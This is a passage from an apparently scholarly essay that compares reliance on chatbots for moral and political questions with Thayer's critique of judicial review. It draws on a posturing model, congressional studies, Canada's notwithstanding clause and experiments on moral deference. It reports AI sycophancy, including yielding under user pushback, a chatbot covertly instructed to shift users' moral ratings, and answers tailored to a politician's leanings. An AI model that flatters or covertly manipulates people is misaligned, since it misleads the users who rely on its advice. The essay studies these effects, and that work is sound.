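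Surveys suggest that a sizeable minority of Americans consult chatbots about politics and that most are uneasy about going further:

- Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. About four in ten used chatbots to search for information, and 13% used them to get news.
- Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) found in April that 56% of 1,000 adults never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics. Some 63% were uncomfortable with using one to help choose a candidate.
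- In a May poll weighted to represent registered voters, caucusai (2026), in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, found that 15% planned to get political information from chatbots. Many more were likely to come across AI-written summaries in Google searches without looking for them.

There is no good figure for how often people ask an AI to settle a value question. OpenAI's regular usage statistics, in *Signals individual data* (2026), sort messages by broad topic and by whether the user is asking for information, requesting a task or expressing a view, but give no separate share for moral or political questions. An earlier OpenAI study found that 28.3% of chats sought "practical guidance", a much-quoted figure reported in The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched*, but that category includes how-to advice, so the figure is little help in estimating how many chats concern ethics. Broad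 categories can also hide the relevant conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) examined 202,590 conversations donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and found that a fixed list of topics had put some uses, including religion and self-reflection, into generic categories.

Even if only one in a thousand of OpenAI's weekly users asked one value question a week, that would still be 1.2 million questions a week, a larger caseload of moral questions than any court system has ever had.

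### Public reasons and private answers

The justices in *Glucksberg* published their reasons. Five of them wrote separately, and some left room for a future challenge by a patient in severe pain. Anyone could read these opinions and attack them, as newspapers and law reviews had attacked Frankfurter's in 1940.

Chatbots give reasons too, and in one respect they do better than judges. The man whose mother is dying can challenge any step of the answer, ask for it in simpler words, or request the best case for the opposite conclusion, whereas no litigant can cross-examine a judge about a judgment. For people who use a chatbot in this way Thayer's worry is weaker. But they have to think of asking for the dissent, while a court that divides prints its dissent alongside the decision. The explanation may also be a poor guide to what produced the answer, since a language model can generate a plausible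 justification that played little part in it. (Judges sometimes do the same.)

The privacy of chatbot answers strengthens the worry. When West Virginia's school board borrowed Frankfurter's words to defend its flag salute, everyone could see where the words came from and argue with them. If chatbots gave a million residents a weak argument about assisted dying, no newspaper could answer it, because no editor would have seen the replies. Outsiders see only samples, such as conversations that users donate or share and studies that companies publish about their own products. The residents might not know that their neighbours had read much the same thing. Privacy does let people raise doubts with a chatbot that they would not voice at a public meeting. But Thayer wanted citizens to fight questions out with each other, and a private chat involves only one citizen.

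### Appointing and overruling the decider

Presidents choose Supreme Court justices and the Senate confirms them, so voters have a slow, indirect say in who decides cases. Roosevelt's appointments, for example, helped end the compulsory flag salute. Voters have no comparable say over a chatbot, because employees of a private company decide how to train it.

In the Anthropic study, a few employees set out to change the advice that a great many people receive, and they needed no election or hearing to do it. They found that Claude's replies were sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with the user or to flatter, in 9% of the guidance conversations and in 25% of those about relationships. They wrote artificial relationship problems, used them to train the next models, and then tested those models on difficult real conversations. In relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about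 half as often as its predecessor. Most people would call this an improvement, though the researchers could not be sure how much of it the new training data had caused.

Users can go elsewhere, whereas litigants cannot choose a different Supreme Court. In practice, though, users' choice is narrower. Rijo cites an estimate by the research firm Comscore that ChatGPT and Gemini together received 80% of the prompts Americans sent to seven leading assistants in June 2026. All this may matter little to Thayer's warning, because his complaint about lost habits would apply equally to elected judges and to a chatbot whose makers answered to the voters.

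People who lose a constitutional case can appeal or work to get the decision overruled, and if the court only upheld a law, they can persuade their fellow citizens to change it. Supporters of assisted dying in Washington did this eleven years after losing their case. A chatbot user who dislikes an answer can rephrase the question, object to the reply or try a different product within a minute. The answer isn't binding, so in this respect Thayer's worry is weaker when applied to AI.

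People learn much less from contesting a chatbot's answer than from contesting a court's decision. To overturn a court's decision, they have to convince others and may discover that they were wrong, whereas a chatbot may give way if they just complain. Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 18% of the guidance conversations in which users pushed back, against 9% of those in which they didn't. Most conversations with pushback showed no sycophancy, and some objections will have been good ones, but an adviser that gives way more often under pressure is not much of a check on the user. A successful objection also changes the answer only in that conversation, so everyone else still gets the old one.

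### Related arguments about AI and self-government

Other writers have asked how AI might affect self-government, and their arguments resemble Thayer's but rest on different grounds. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the legal philosopher John Danaher considers what happens when governments rely on algorithms. By "algocracy" he means a system in which computer programs gather and organise the information used in public decisions, and so limit how people can take part in those decisions.

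Danaher adapts an argument by the philosopher David Estlund. If a government's right to rule comes from producing good outcomes, and some people know better than others how to produce them, then it seems that those people should be in charge. Estlund saw this conclusion as a threat because people are entitled to reasons they can understand. Danaher applies the argument to algorithms instead of experts. He argues that a legitimate procedure must let people participate in it and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by reducing the scope for both. He illustrates this with Amazon warehouses where software assigns goods to any available shelf space. The system wastes less, but no worker can find anything without the software's directions. He fears that public decisions could gradually become dependent on algorithms in the same way, through steps that each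 seemed sensible at the time.

Danaher accepts that programmers may in principle be able to make the algorithms easier to understand, but he expects trade secrets, machine learning and the building of programs on top of other programs to make this very hard. He also thinks a rough account of a system's purpose is not enough when the state uses the system to coerce people who are supposed to be its equals. He does not want to dismantle such systems, since they might catch more tax evaders and might be less biased than officials. He looks for ways to keep people involved, such as human review, but doubts that any of them would be enough alone.

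Danaher's argument is about the right to coerce. It would apply to a state that let software decide which patients qualified for a lethal prescription, but not to a chatbot's opinion on assisted dying, which coerces nobody. Thayer worried that relying on courts weakens people's sense of moral responsibility. American constitutional courts meet much of Danaher's standard because they hear both sides in public and publish their reasons, but Thayer still objected to relying on them. An AI whose workings everyone could inspect would go a long way towards satisfying Danaher, but it would not satisfy Thayer, because people can rely on an adviser without checking its reasoning, even when they could.

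The values of Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, are closer to Thayer's. Writing about AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks for a user with little supervision, they argue that taking part in public decisions is worthwhile partly because it teaches citizens to govern themselves. But they accept more delegation than Thayer did, because governments need expertise and people can reasonably differ over how much politics they want in their lives. By that reasoning, a voter who lets a chatbot summarise forty pages of an assisted-dying bill may be dividing labour sensibly.

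Most of the dangers Lazar and Cuéllar describe involve somebody gaining power at the public's expense, whereas Thayer worried about judges who were honest and often right. They expect agents to displace many office workers, which could win support for authoritarian politicians, and to enrich companies that are already very powerful. Governments could use agents to watch their citizens, and AI companies could win people's trust and then steer their beliefs on someone else's behalf. Faced with the million conversations about assisted dying, Lazar and Cuéllar would want to know whether a company or a campaign had shaped the answers, while Thayer would have been uneasy even if the answers were impartial and sound. One safeguard they discuss, a competitive market in which users can easily switch between agents, could protect people from dishonest advisers but would do little about the habit of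 relying on an adviser, even an honest one.

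## Taking less care because someone else will catch the mistake

The legislators Thayer described excused careless lawmaking by saying that the courts would correct it. Economists call this moral hazard, a term from insurance. A driver whose insurer pays for accidents has less reason to avoid them. Law & Liberty's *Judicial Review as Moral Hazard for Legislators and Citizens* applies the idea to Thayer, with the court as the insurer and the unconstitutional law as the accident. The comparison explains why a legislator might take less care, but it doesn't show how much less, or whether courts prevent more bad laws than they encourage. A formal model can at least show what the answers depend on.

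### A mayor who wants to look competent

*Judicial Review as a Response to Political Posturing* (Fox and Stephenson, 2011) models posturing, in which a politician takes bold action to look competent. An earlier draft, *Judicial Review and Democratic Failure* (Fox and Stephenson, 2010), illustrates this with a company that asks a mayor to seize some houses in a run-down district, compensate the owners and hand over the land for a commercial building. Voters think such seizures are usually a bad idea but occasionally right, for example when a few owners are holding out against a project that would benefit the whole town.

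The mayor is the model's leader, and he chooses between a normal policy (leave the houses alone) and an extraordinary one (seize them). The model has five quantities:

- *p* is the probability that the normal policy is right, before anyone investigates. It is more than one half.
- *q* is the probability that the leader is competent. A competent leader knows which policy is right, while an uninformed one knows only *p*.
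- *γ* (gamma) is the probability that the judge's own reading of the case is right. It is at least one half but less than *p*.
- *α* (alpha) is the weight the leader puts on good policy. The rest of his concern is for re-election.
- *π* (pi) is how often an uninformed leader chooses the extraordinary policy anyway.

The leader, the voter and the judge all want the right policy. The trouble arises only because the leader also wants to keep his job and the voter can't tell whether the leader is informed.

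Suppose that *p* is 0.7 and that three mayors in ten are competent. An uninformed mayor is right 70% of the time if he leaves the houses alone and 30% of the time if he seizes them, so gambling on a seizure lowers his expected policy payoff by 0.4. An ambitious mayor may still gamble to impress voters. If uninformed mayors never seized houses, voters would be certain that any mayor who did so was competent, and would give a mayor who did nothing only a 23% chance of being competent. As more uninformed mayors gamble, a seizure impresses voters less. Even mayors who cared only about re-election would gamble just 30% of the time, because competent mayors have good reason to seize houses that often, and if uninformed mayors did so more often, voters would start to see a seizure as a sign of incompetence.

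### The bailout effect and the legitimation effect

In a version of this example with a judge, she can strike down a seizure but cannot order one, and her own reading of a case is right 60% of the time. If she follows that reading whenever the mayor orders a seizure, the final policy is also right 60% of the time. The uninformed mayor's gamble now lowers the chance of the right policy by 10 percentage points, from 70% to 60%, instead of by 40. Without the judge, a mayor who cared equally about policy and re-election would gamble only if it raised his chance of re-election by more than 40 points. With the judge, he would gamble if it raised that chance by more than 10. Fox and Stephenson call this the bailout effect.

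| What the judge does with a seizure | Chance that the final policy is right | Cost of an uninformed gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Upholds it every time (or there is no judge) | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Follows her own reading, which is right 60% of the time | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Strikes it down every time | 0.7 | 0 |

Even a judge who decided by coin toss whether to strike down a risky measure would halve the expected harm from proposing it. If the judge strikes down every seizure, a mayor can propose as many as he likes without any risk to the town.

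Voters also see the ruling, which usually discourages recklessness. In the example, the judge would strike down 40% of competent mayors' seizures, all by mistake, and 54% of uninformed mayors' seizures. A defeat in court is therefore some evidence of incompetence, and an uninformed mayor who gambles should expect more defeats. Fox and Stephenson call this the legitimation effect. The evidence is slight with a judge this inaccurate, but a more accurate judge would expose more of the uninformed mayors who gamble. Fox and Stephenson prove that either this effect or the opposing one can be larger, so review can make leaders less reckless or more so.

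The prospect of a bailout by the courts affects only leaders who care about policy. A mayor who wants only votes doesn't mind if the town gets a bad policy, so he gains nothing from a judge who prevents it. Fairly conscientious leaders would hold back if nobody were there to stop the damage, so a court can tempt them into carelessness. Thayer's careless legislators, by contrast, sound like men who had stopped caring, so this mechanism would have little effect on them.

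### Why a better judge can make leaders less careful

When the judge follows her own reading, the loss from an uninformed gamble is *p* minus *γ*. If *p* is 0.7 and her accuracy, *γ*, rises from 0.6 to 0.69, the loss drops from 0.1 to 0.01. The smaller loss makes gambling more attractive, but voters also learn more from her rulings, so the net effect on gambling is uncertain. Improving the judge can also do harm in another way.

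A judge who knows her judgment is unreliable will often defer, because the mayor may know something she doesn't. In the example, she upholds every seizure if uninformed mayors gamble less than about 17% of the time, strikes down every one if they gamble more than about 77% of the time, and relies on her own judgment in between. A more accurate judge relies on her own judgment over a wider range. So a judge who always deferred, and therefore rescued nobody, can begin to intervene when her accuracy improves.

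Fox and Stephenson give an example with *p* at 0.8, half of all leaders competent, and leaders who put a weight of only 0.2 on policy. If the judge is right 50.1% of the time, she defers, uninformed leaders gamble about 12% of the time, and voters get the right policy in 86.42% of cases. If she is right 70.1% of the time, she relies more on her own reading, uninformed leaders gamble about 15% of the time, and voters get the right policy in 86.26% of cases. The loss is tiny, and with other numbers a better judge helps. The example shows only that a more accurate reviewer is not always an improvement.

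In such cases the judge would do better if she could promise in advance to uphold whatever leaders proposed, since they would then gamble less. Fox and Stephenson suggest that some doctrines by which courts refuse to hear certain kinds of cases may work as such promises. Thayer's clear-mistake rule could work the same way. But the promise is hard to keep, because once a doubtful law has reached the court, the judge can improve matters by striking it down.

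The timing of review also affects how much care leaders take. *Judicial Review Timing and Legislative Posturing*, by Ward and Gabel, models a policy that lasts for two periods and a judge who may rule either before the first or between the two. With the numbers used above, the loss from an uninformed gamble over both periods is 0.8 if there is no judge, 0.2 if she rules at the start and 0.5 if she rules halfway through, because by then the bad policy has already done some harm. Leaders therefore never gamble more under late review than under early review, and often gamble less. Voters may still prefer early review if their politicians care mostly about re-election, since those politicians will gamble anyway and an early ruling prevents all of the damage. Most constitutional courts, including American ones, usually rule after a law has taken effect, so they prevent only part of the harm.

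Leaders in the model either know the right answer or don't, and they can't find out by working harder. The model therefore describes recklessness better than laziness, but Thayer accused legislators of both.

### Constitutional debate in Congress

If Thayer was right, members of Congress would think harder about the Constitution when the Supreme Court leaves them alone. *Constitutional Deliberation in Congress* (Pickerill, 2004) found nearly the opposite. Pickerill studied debates about federalism, the division of power between the national government and the states, because the Court had enforced it in some periods and ignored it in others. Whittington's *James Madison Has Left the Building* reviews the evidence in detail.

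In 1916, when the Court was fairly active in limiting national power, members of Congress argued intensely over whether they could restrict child labour. From the New Deal of the 1930s until the 1990s, the Court mostly left such limits to Congress. In the early 1990s Congress banned guns near schools, required background checks on gun buyers and passed the Violence Against Women Act, and hardly anyone asked whether these were matters for the states. The Court then struck down all or part of each law. When Congress considered a hate crimes bill in the late 1990s, members were raising federalism objections again.

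On this evidence, the prospect of review makes legislators pay more attention to the Constitution without making them think for themselves. As Whittington describes the findings, members wanted to predict what the judges would accept, and their debates were "an echo of the courts". This fits Thayer's complaint that concern with legality displaces concern with justice better than it fits his complaint about carelessness.

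Pickerill interviewed more than forty people involved in the bills of the 1990s, mostly congressional staff, and also found some careless legislators, who expected the courts to fix any constitutional errors. One senator said that policy came first in moving a bill, then finding the votes, then "six other things, then constitutionality". A lobbyist said that losing in court does politicians no harm, because they can tell constituents that they passed the bill and blame the judges.

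If the lobbyist is right, the legitimation effect hardly operates in Congress, perhaps because the Court rules so late. Among the federal laws it struck down between 1953 and 1997, the median time from passage to invalidation was just under ten years, long enough for several elections. Fox and Stephenson note that if review comes only after the election, leaders still get a bailout but voters can't use the ruling when they vote. A ten-year wait also weakens the bailout, since a bad law can do a great deal of harm in that time.

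Pickerill also found that Congress acted to save the policy after the Court's decision in 48% of the cases, usually by amending the law to satisfy the judges and only once by amending the Constitution. Legislators took a median of nearly four years to make these repairs, and they rarely disputed the Court's reading.

Whittington thinks the case for Pickerill's explanation is good but not conclusive. The bills from the 1990s are ones that interested the Court, and Congress might debate other subjects, such as free speech or war powers, more seriously. The largest early jump in references to federalism in the *Congressional Record* came before the Court's first major decision on the subject in 1995, so party politics may have influenced both Congress and the Court. His own study of committee hearings found that members discussed the Constitution fairly routinely.

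A follower of Thayer could also reply that the Court deferred to Congress on federalism while vigorously enforcing other parts of the Constitution, so members of Congress may have kept the general habit of leaving the Constitution to judges. The Law & Liberty essay suggests something similar about citizens: when courts protect some rights strictly and others hardly at all, people may think judges are protecting more than they are, and take less care where nobody is checking. If so, a partial safeguard could be worse than either a full one or none. Donald Morgan's earlier history of Congress, which Whittington cites, offers this reply some support. Morgan thought that members had accepted a duty to judge constitutional questions for themselves until around the time of the New Deal. But Thayer had expected deference to restore that sense of duty, and decades of deference on federalism did not.

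### Canada's notwithstanding clause

Canada has tried a different remedy. Its Charter of Rights and Freedoms lets courts strike down laws, but section 33, the notwithstanding clause, allows Parliament or a provincial legislature to declare that a law will operate despite certain Charter rights, including freedom of religion and equality. Each declaration lasts five years, and a legislature can renew it as often as it likes. Because legislators can overrule the judges, they have less excuse for leaving it to the courts to consider whether a law respects those rights.

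When Tushnet examined the notwithstanding clause in 1995, it had not cured democratic debilitation. Provincial governments have since become much more willing to use it. Quebec's Bill 21, passed in 2019, bans some public employees from wearing religious symbols such as headscarves at work. The legislature invoked the clause at once, before any court had ruled on the law. Macfarlane (2026), in *What the Supreme Court got right, and very wrong*, takes this as an implicit admission that the law violated the Charter. Alberta and Saskatchewan have also invoked the clause pre-emptively, according to Policy Magazine's *Rights, Freedoms, and the Notwithstanding Clause in a Quebec Election Year*. Critics summarised in Harvard Law Review (2026) say that using the clause does governments less political damage each time.

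On 27 November 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld almost all of Bill 21. Hartery (2026), in *Supreme Confusion, Notwithstanding*, reports that all seven justices found one breach, in how the law applies to members of the legislature, because the notwithstanding clause does not cover democratic rights. Three would also have struck down central provisions under the Charter's guarantee of equality between men and women.

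Quebec's legislators were not relying on the courts to correct Bill 21, since they had done what they could to prevent that. The bailout effect therefore cannot explain the law. Taking responsibility also did not make them protect the minority. In *The Charter's Missing Safeguard*, Rovinsky (2026) argues that the Charter's designers expected voters to punish misuse of the notwithstanding clause, but that voters have no reason to do so when most of them support the restriction. The families in Minersville likewise could not count on voters to punish their school board.

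However, relying on judges also has a danger for minorities. In a companion paper, *The Distributional Effects of Minority-Protective Judicial Review*, Fox and Stephenson (2011) show that review can lead politicians who sympathise with a minority to adopt harsher policies against it. A sympathetic leader who wants to look tough can imitate his rivals and rely on the court to limit the damage. A legislator who invokes the clause gives up that protection, so he has to be willing to see the policy he votes for take effect.

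The most interesting part of the ruling for Thayer's argument is that four justices held that courts can still consider whether a law violates Charter rights when the notwithstanding clause keeps it in force. A court could then declare that a law breaches the Charter without stopping the law. In the model's terms, voters would get the judge's information without politicians getting a bailout. Fox and Stephenson's 2010 draft gives some reason to expect this to help, since they found that voters are more likely to gain from review if the judge can publish her own assessment as well as a verdict. In *SCC's Bill 21 ruling offers new tool to challenge notwithstanding clause uses*, Mach (2026) reports lawyers saying that the ruling could bring more challenges to laws that invoke the clause. Nobody yet knows whether Canadian voters will care about a declaration that has no legal effect. The Court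 will hear a Saskatchewan case on such declarations in March 2027.

### Officials who have a chatbot check their work

Ministers and civil servants already use chatbots to draft and test their ideas. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, by the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, collects examples from Germany, Switzerland and Britain. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often uses chatbots for an hour or two a day. He gives a chatbot loose thoughts, asks it to structure them and add two or three ideas, thinks about the reply and repeats the process four or five times. When AlgorithmWatch asked to see his official prompts, his ministry answered that he had never used a chatbot in his role as minister.

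Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, said he had tried an AI tool on a pension bill and was astonished by what it offered, including specific wording. In Britain, a freedom of information request revealed seven questions that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had asked ChatGPT, including why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. In the summer of 2025, more than 6,000 British officials were sending about 30,000 messages a week to a government chatbot called Redbox. The government later began to replace it with commercial products. There is a well-known suspicion, which AlgorithmWatch calls unprovable, that the Trump administration took the formula for its April 2025 tariffs from a chatbot.

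These reports show that officials use chatbots, but not that doing so makes them less careful. Wildberger's four or five rounds could mean he thinks more than he used to. To find out, researchers could ask officials to assess a set of proposals, tell half of them that an AI will check the work before it counts, and compare how long the two groups spend and how many planted errors they miss.

Fox and Stephenson's model predicts that this kind of checking will encourage less posturing than one might expect. A mayor who announces a seizure and loses in court still gets credit for boldness. If he asks a chatbot in private and drops the idea when it objects, voters never hear of it and he gets no credit. A mayor determined to impress them can ignore the chatbot, and it won't stop the seizure.

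Officials are still tempted to save time. Suppose, with invented figures, that careful officials make 10 mistakes in every 100 decisions and hasty ones make 40. With nobody checking, rushing adds 30 mistakes. If an AI catches half of all mistakes and the officials accept its corrections, careful officials let 5 through and hasty ones 20, so rushing adds only 15. If it catches nine in ten, the figures are 1 and 4, and rushing adds only 3. A better checker reduces the harm from rushing, just as a better judge reduces the harm from legislators gambling that a law is constitutional.

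With AI, nothing like the legitimation effect discourages officials from taking less care. A court's ruling is public, so a leader who keeps losing may look foolish, but when a chatbot corrects a minister's draft, only the minister knows. This is the reverse of the Canadian declaration, because the chatbot fixes the official's mistake without informing voters.

Officials may also misjudge how good the checker is. In the model, everyone knows *γ*, and a weak judge knows that she is weak and defers, but a chatbot may give poor advice confidently. Suppose an official believes that an AI is right 69% of the time on a question where the presumption is right 70% of the time. He will think the expected loss from a gamble is only 0.01. If the AI is really no better than a coin toss, the expected loss is 0.2.

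AlgorithmWatch's own small tests show one way this can happen. Its researchers asked chatbots which of two policies the evidence most strongly supported, and varied the politician for whom the answer was meant. In one case, switching between a centre-left and a centre-right politician reversed the answer. The researchers stress that this was not a general pattern. But a chatbot that adapts its view of the evidence to the politician whose work it is checking is least likely to catch mistakes that fit the politician's preferences.

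AlgorithmWatch cites a warning from the Institute for Government, a British think tank, that officials may pass chatbot answers up to ministers without anyone considering the trade-offs. The junior official may assume that the minister will weigh them, while the minister may assume that the staff and the software already have.

The model applies better to citizens with real influence over a decision, such as members of a school board or a jury, than to ordinary voters. The bailout effect works by reducing the consequences of a mistake, and one careless vote very rarely changes a result anyway. Whatever care voters take must come mostly from interest or a sense of duty, and the model doesn't cover whether a chatbot weakens those.

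### When the AI is the better judge

Fox and Stephenson assume that the judge's reading is less reliable than the initial presumption, so that *γ* is below *p*. That assumption makes an uninformed gamble a mistake. If instead the presumption is right 70% of the time and the reviewer 90% of the time, a mayor who proposes a seizure just to get the reviewer's opinion raises the chance of a good result from 0.7 to 0.9. Proposing the seizure is then no longer reckless, because it is a better way to decide than relying on the presumption.

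The same holds for the hasty officials. Careful officials with no AI let 10 mistakes through. If they become hasty and the AI catches half of all mistakes, 20 get through, so the public would have been better off without the AI. If the AI catches nine in ten, only 4 get through, even if every official rushes. The break-even point is three in four. Above it, someone who objects to the officials' carelessness can no longer argue that it makes decisions worse than they were without the AI.

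Fox and Stephenson add the qualification that voters can be worse off with a judge even when she is more reliable than the presumption in favor of the normal policy. Suppose that the presumption is right 70% of the time, the judge is right 75% of the time, and half of all leaders are competent and always right. If leaders care almost entirely about policy and there is no judge, the uninformed ones stick to the normal policy, and voters get the right result in 85% of cases. With the judge, uninformed leaders always propose the extraordinary policy in order to get her opinion. She cannot tell their proposals from those of competent leaders, so she also blocks a quarter of the competent leaders' sound proposals, and voters get the right result in just under 84% of cases. The loss arises because she overrules people who know more than she does, so an AI that was more accurate than everyone it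 checked would not cause it.

Elections could still suffer, because voters in the model judge a leader's competence by his decisions. If an AI corrects every draft before anyone sees it, a poor official's work will look much like a good one's. How much this matters depends on how often officials have to act without the AI, for instance in a crisis or when they need to notice that its advice is wrong.

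All these calculations assume a right answer that everyone would accept if they had the facts. That is plausible for much of what a ministry does, but much less so for assisted dying or Bill 21, where people who agree on every fact still disagree about what to do. On such questions, nobody can say that an AI catches nine mistakes in ten without first deciding what counts as a mistake.

When an AI does decide better, the objection to relying on it has to be Thayer's educative one, that a people who leave their mistakes for someone else to catch lose something even if every mistake gets caught. The model cannot test this, because its voters value only good policies and competent leaders, not having worked out the answer themselves.

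## Accepting a verdict without weighing the reasons

An official who rushes because an AI will check the work has still made a decision. Thayer's voters did less, since they welcomed the judges' verdict without asking whether the reasons were good. Philosophers call this moral deference, which means adopting a moral view because an adviser holds it, without judging the reasons oneself. They disagree about whether anything is wrong with it. Psychologists have recently begun to measure how readily people defer to an AI in this way.

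### Is anything wrong with moral deference?

Most deference is harmless. Few people would object to a voter relying on a chatbot for a fact, such as how many patients used an assisted-dying law last year, if the figure was reliable. It seems stranger for the voter to ask whether the law is just and adopt whatever answer the chatbot gives.

Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, explains this by what the person fails to acquire. Suppose that a man agrees to sell an old laptop to his uncle for $200 and then finds a stranger who will pay $300. A friend he trusts says that he should sell it to his uncle. If she is right and he believes her, he may well know what he ought to do. But Hills, a philosopher at Oxford, would say that he still lacks moral understanding, which means grasping why a moral claim is true. She breaks it down into six abilities. Someone who understands why the laptop should go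 to the uncle can:

- follow another person's explanation of why it should;
- explain it in his own words;
- draw the conclusion from the reason (he promised);
- draw the right conclusion in a similar case, such as a car he has promised to a neighbour;
- supply the reason if he starts from the conclusion;
- supply the reason in the similar case too.

People have to practise these abilities, as they do riding a bicycle, and can't easily learn them from an explanation. A man who only takes his friend's word will need her advice again the next time a promise becomes inconvenient. He also does the right thing without acting on the reason that makes it right, like a shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone told him to.

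Hills accepts that children may defer, and so may adults who have good reason to distrust their own judgment. She discusses the philosopher Karen Jones's example of Peter, a man who sincerely opposed sexism but could recognise only blatant cases of it. Jones thought he should have taken women's word for the rest. Hills also doesn't object to advice that people examine critically before they accept it.

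Other philosophers doubt that the problem is a lack of understanding. Paulina Sliwa, in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, argues that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's account cannot explain why first-hand experience matters so much to moral understanding. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, points out that people often trust their own gut feeling about a case without being able to explain it, and hardly anyone finds that objectionable.

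David Enoch goes further in *Moral Deference* and defends deference. He argues that people have a duty, other things being equal, to minimise their risk of doing wrong, so deferring to an expert who is more likely to be right can be a duty. The argument is strongest when somebody else would suffer from the mistake. A citizen who insists on working out for himself whether a war is just may improve his moral understanding, but if he gets it wrong, other people will die. By the same reasoning, Frankfurter was wrong to let the Gobitas children suffer so that other people could learn tolerance.

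Fileva accepts that high stakes can justify deferring, but her explanation of why it makes people uneasy is close to Thayer's. She thinks modern Western societies treat working out what is right as a shared task, which she calls collective moral governance. They expect every capable adult to take part, much as they expect citizens to take part in politics. Someone who says "I believe the war is just because Beth told me that it is" has not done his share, even if Beth is right. One such lapse does little harm, but habitual deference is dangerous because a community that consults only a few people's consciences has little protection if those people turn out to be selfish or mistaken. Fileva allows that other societies have relied on elders or religious authorities instead, so her account partly describes one culture's expectations.

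### Reasons and recommendations

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three experiments in Britain on whether people who change their minds after reading an AI's advice are responding to its reasons or only to its recommendation.

In the first experiment, 189 people read six everyday dilemmas, including the one about the laptop. Each dilemma came with four sentences of advice, all of which the researchers had generated with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Some participants saw only advice for the selfish option, and others saw only advice for the generous one. The researchers told some that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from Frederick Shields, who had a PhD in philosophy. Participants then marked on a 100-point scale what the person should do.

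Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read generous advice. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than the AI, but the label made no significant difference to how far the advice moved them. The estimated gap between the two labels was about 2 points, with a margin of error of about 11, so a study with so few participants could have missed a fairly large difference.

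The second experiment tested whether people take an adviser's record into account. The 490 participants answered a dilemma and then asked their own questions of a chatbot called AdviceAI, which the researchers had instructed to be useful to some people and useless to others. When one participant asked the useless version how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share of the work, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. Participants then read advice on their original dilemma and answered it again. They thought the advice came from AdviceAI, but it was the text from the first experiment.

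They had noticed the difference in quality, rating the useful version's advice at 38 and the useless version's at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50. Yet selfish advice moved both groups about 18 points towards the selfish option. Generous advice moved people by about 6 points if they had used the useful version and 11 if they had used the useless one, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

These shifts are probably larger than such advice would usually produce, because the researchers picked two dilemmas in which the advice had worked well in the first experiment. In three of that experiment's six dilemmas, the advice had made no significant difference among people who thought it came from an AI.

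The result is a problem for Enoch's defence of deference, which depends on the adviser being more likely to be right. Half of these participants had just seen strong evidence that their adviser was hopeless, and this made no detectable difference. But a bad adviser can still give a good argument, so participants may have been judging the arguments for themselves rather than deferring.

Landes and colleagues tested this in the third experiment, with 663 people. Everyone used the helpful version of AdviceAI and then read a recommendation to take the selfish option. One group saw the recommendation with the earlier reasons, such as what the seller could do with an extra $100. Another saw no reasons, only a neutral restatement of the dilemma to keep the length similar. The last group read absurd reasons, including that laptops become sentient and may feel underappreciated at $200, and that "mythical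 fortune-telling squirrels" favour the higher price.

Advice with good reasons persuaded people no more than advice with none. Across those two groups, the average answer moved about 8 points towards the selfish option. Among people who read the absurd reasons, it moved about 7 points the other way, though the researchers had not predicted this reversal and treat it cautiously. They conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and adopt it if nothing looks badly wrong. They also cite an experiment by Krügel and colleagues, which used a single dilemma about sacrificing some people to save others and found that adding a justification to ChatGPT's advice made it no more persuasive.

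This conclusion may be slightly unfair to the participants. The reason for taking $300 instead of $200 is obvious, so people who read a bare recommendation could think of it themselves. The "good" reasons were also rather weak. In the first experiment, readers rated the quality of the selfish advice at 39 out of 100 and the generous advice at 79. A better argument about a less familiar question might well have had more effect than a bare recommendation.

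Still, the stated reasons seem to have had very little effect in these cases, and participants did not realise this. They mostly reported that the AI had not affected their answers. Those who read the good reasons were more likely to say the advice had made them rethink, but their answers moved no further than those of people who read no reasons. This lack of awareness could make the habit harder to correct than the one Thayer described, because his legislators said openly that they were leaving matters to the courts.

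### Two weeks later

Changes in people's moral views would matter little if they faded by the next day, so Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested people again after two weeks. They recruited 54 people at the University of Hong Kong and excluded one for incomplete data. The remaining 53, with an average age of about 23, rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly.

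Each participant then discussed four scenarios with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their rating, and four with a chatbot that kept the conversation off morality. If a participant's rating was above the midpoint, the persuading chatbot argued for leniency. If it was below, the chatbot argued for strictness. These were the average ratings for the people who came back:

| Conversation | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
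|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Neutral conversation (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The effect appears to have lasted for the two weeks. Teng and colleagues write that it grew, but the differences between the ratings just after the chat and those at two weeks were not statistically significant. Participants' views on how severely to punish the same acts showed no consistent change.

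The sample was small, and the chatbot was instructed to persuade, unlike an ordinary chatbot asked for advice. The apparent persuasion could also have been regression to the mean. People who give an unusually high or low rating tend to give a more moderate one next time, and this chatbot always pushed towards the middle. Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled out this explanation. The neutral conversations alone cannot rule it out, because their ratings averaged close to the midpoint from the start.

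The experiment also does not show that anyone deferred to the chatbot. The chatbot argued with people, and neither Hills nor Thayer would object to someone hearing a good argument and still accepting it two weeks later. The researchers think that participants were unaware of the attempt to influence them, because participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing. That is indirect evidence at best, since people can notice that someone is trying to persuade them and still like that person.

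### Users who ask for a verdict

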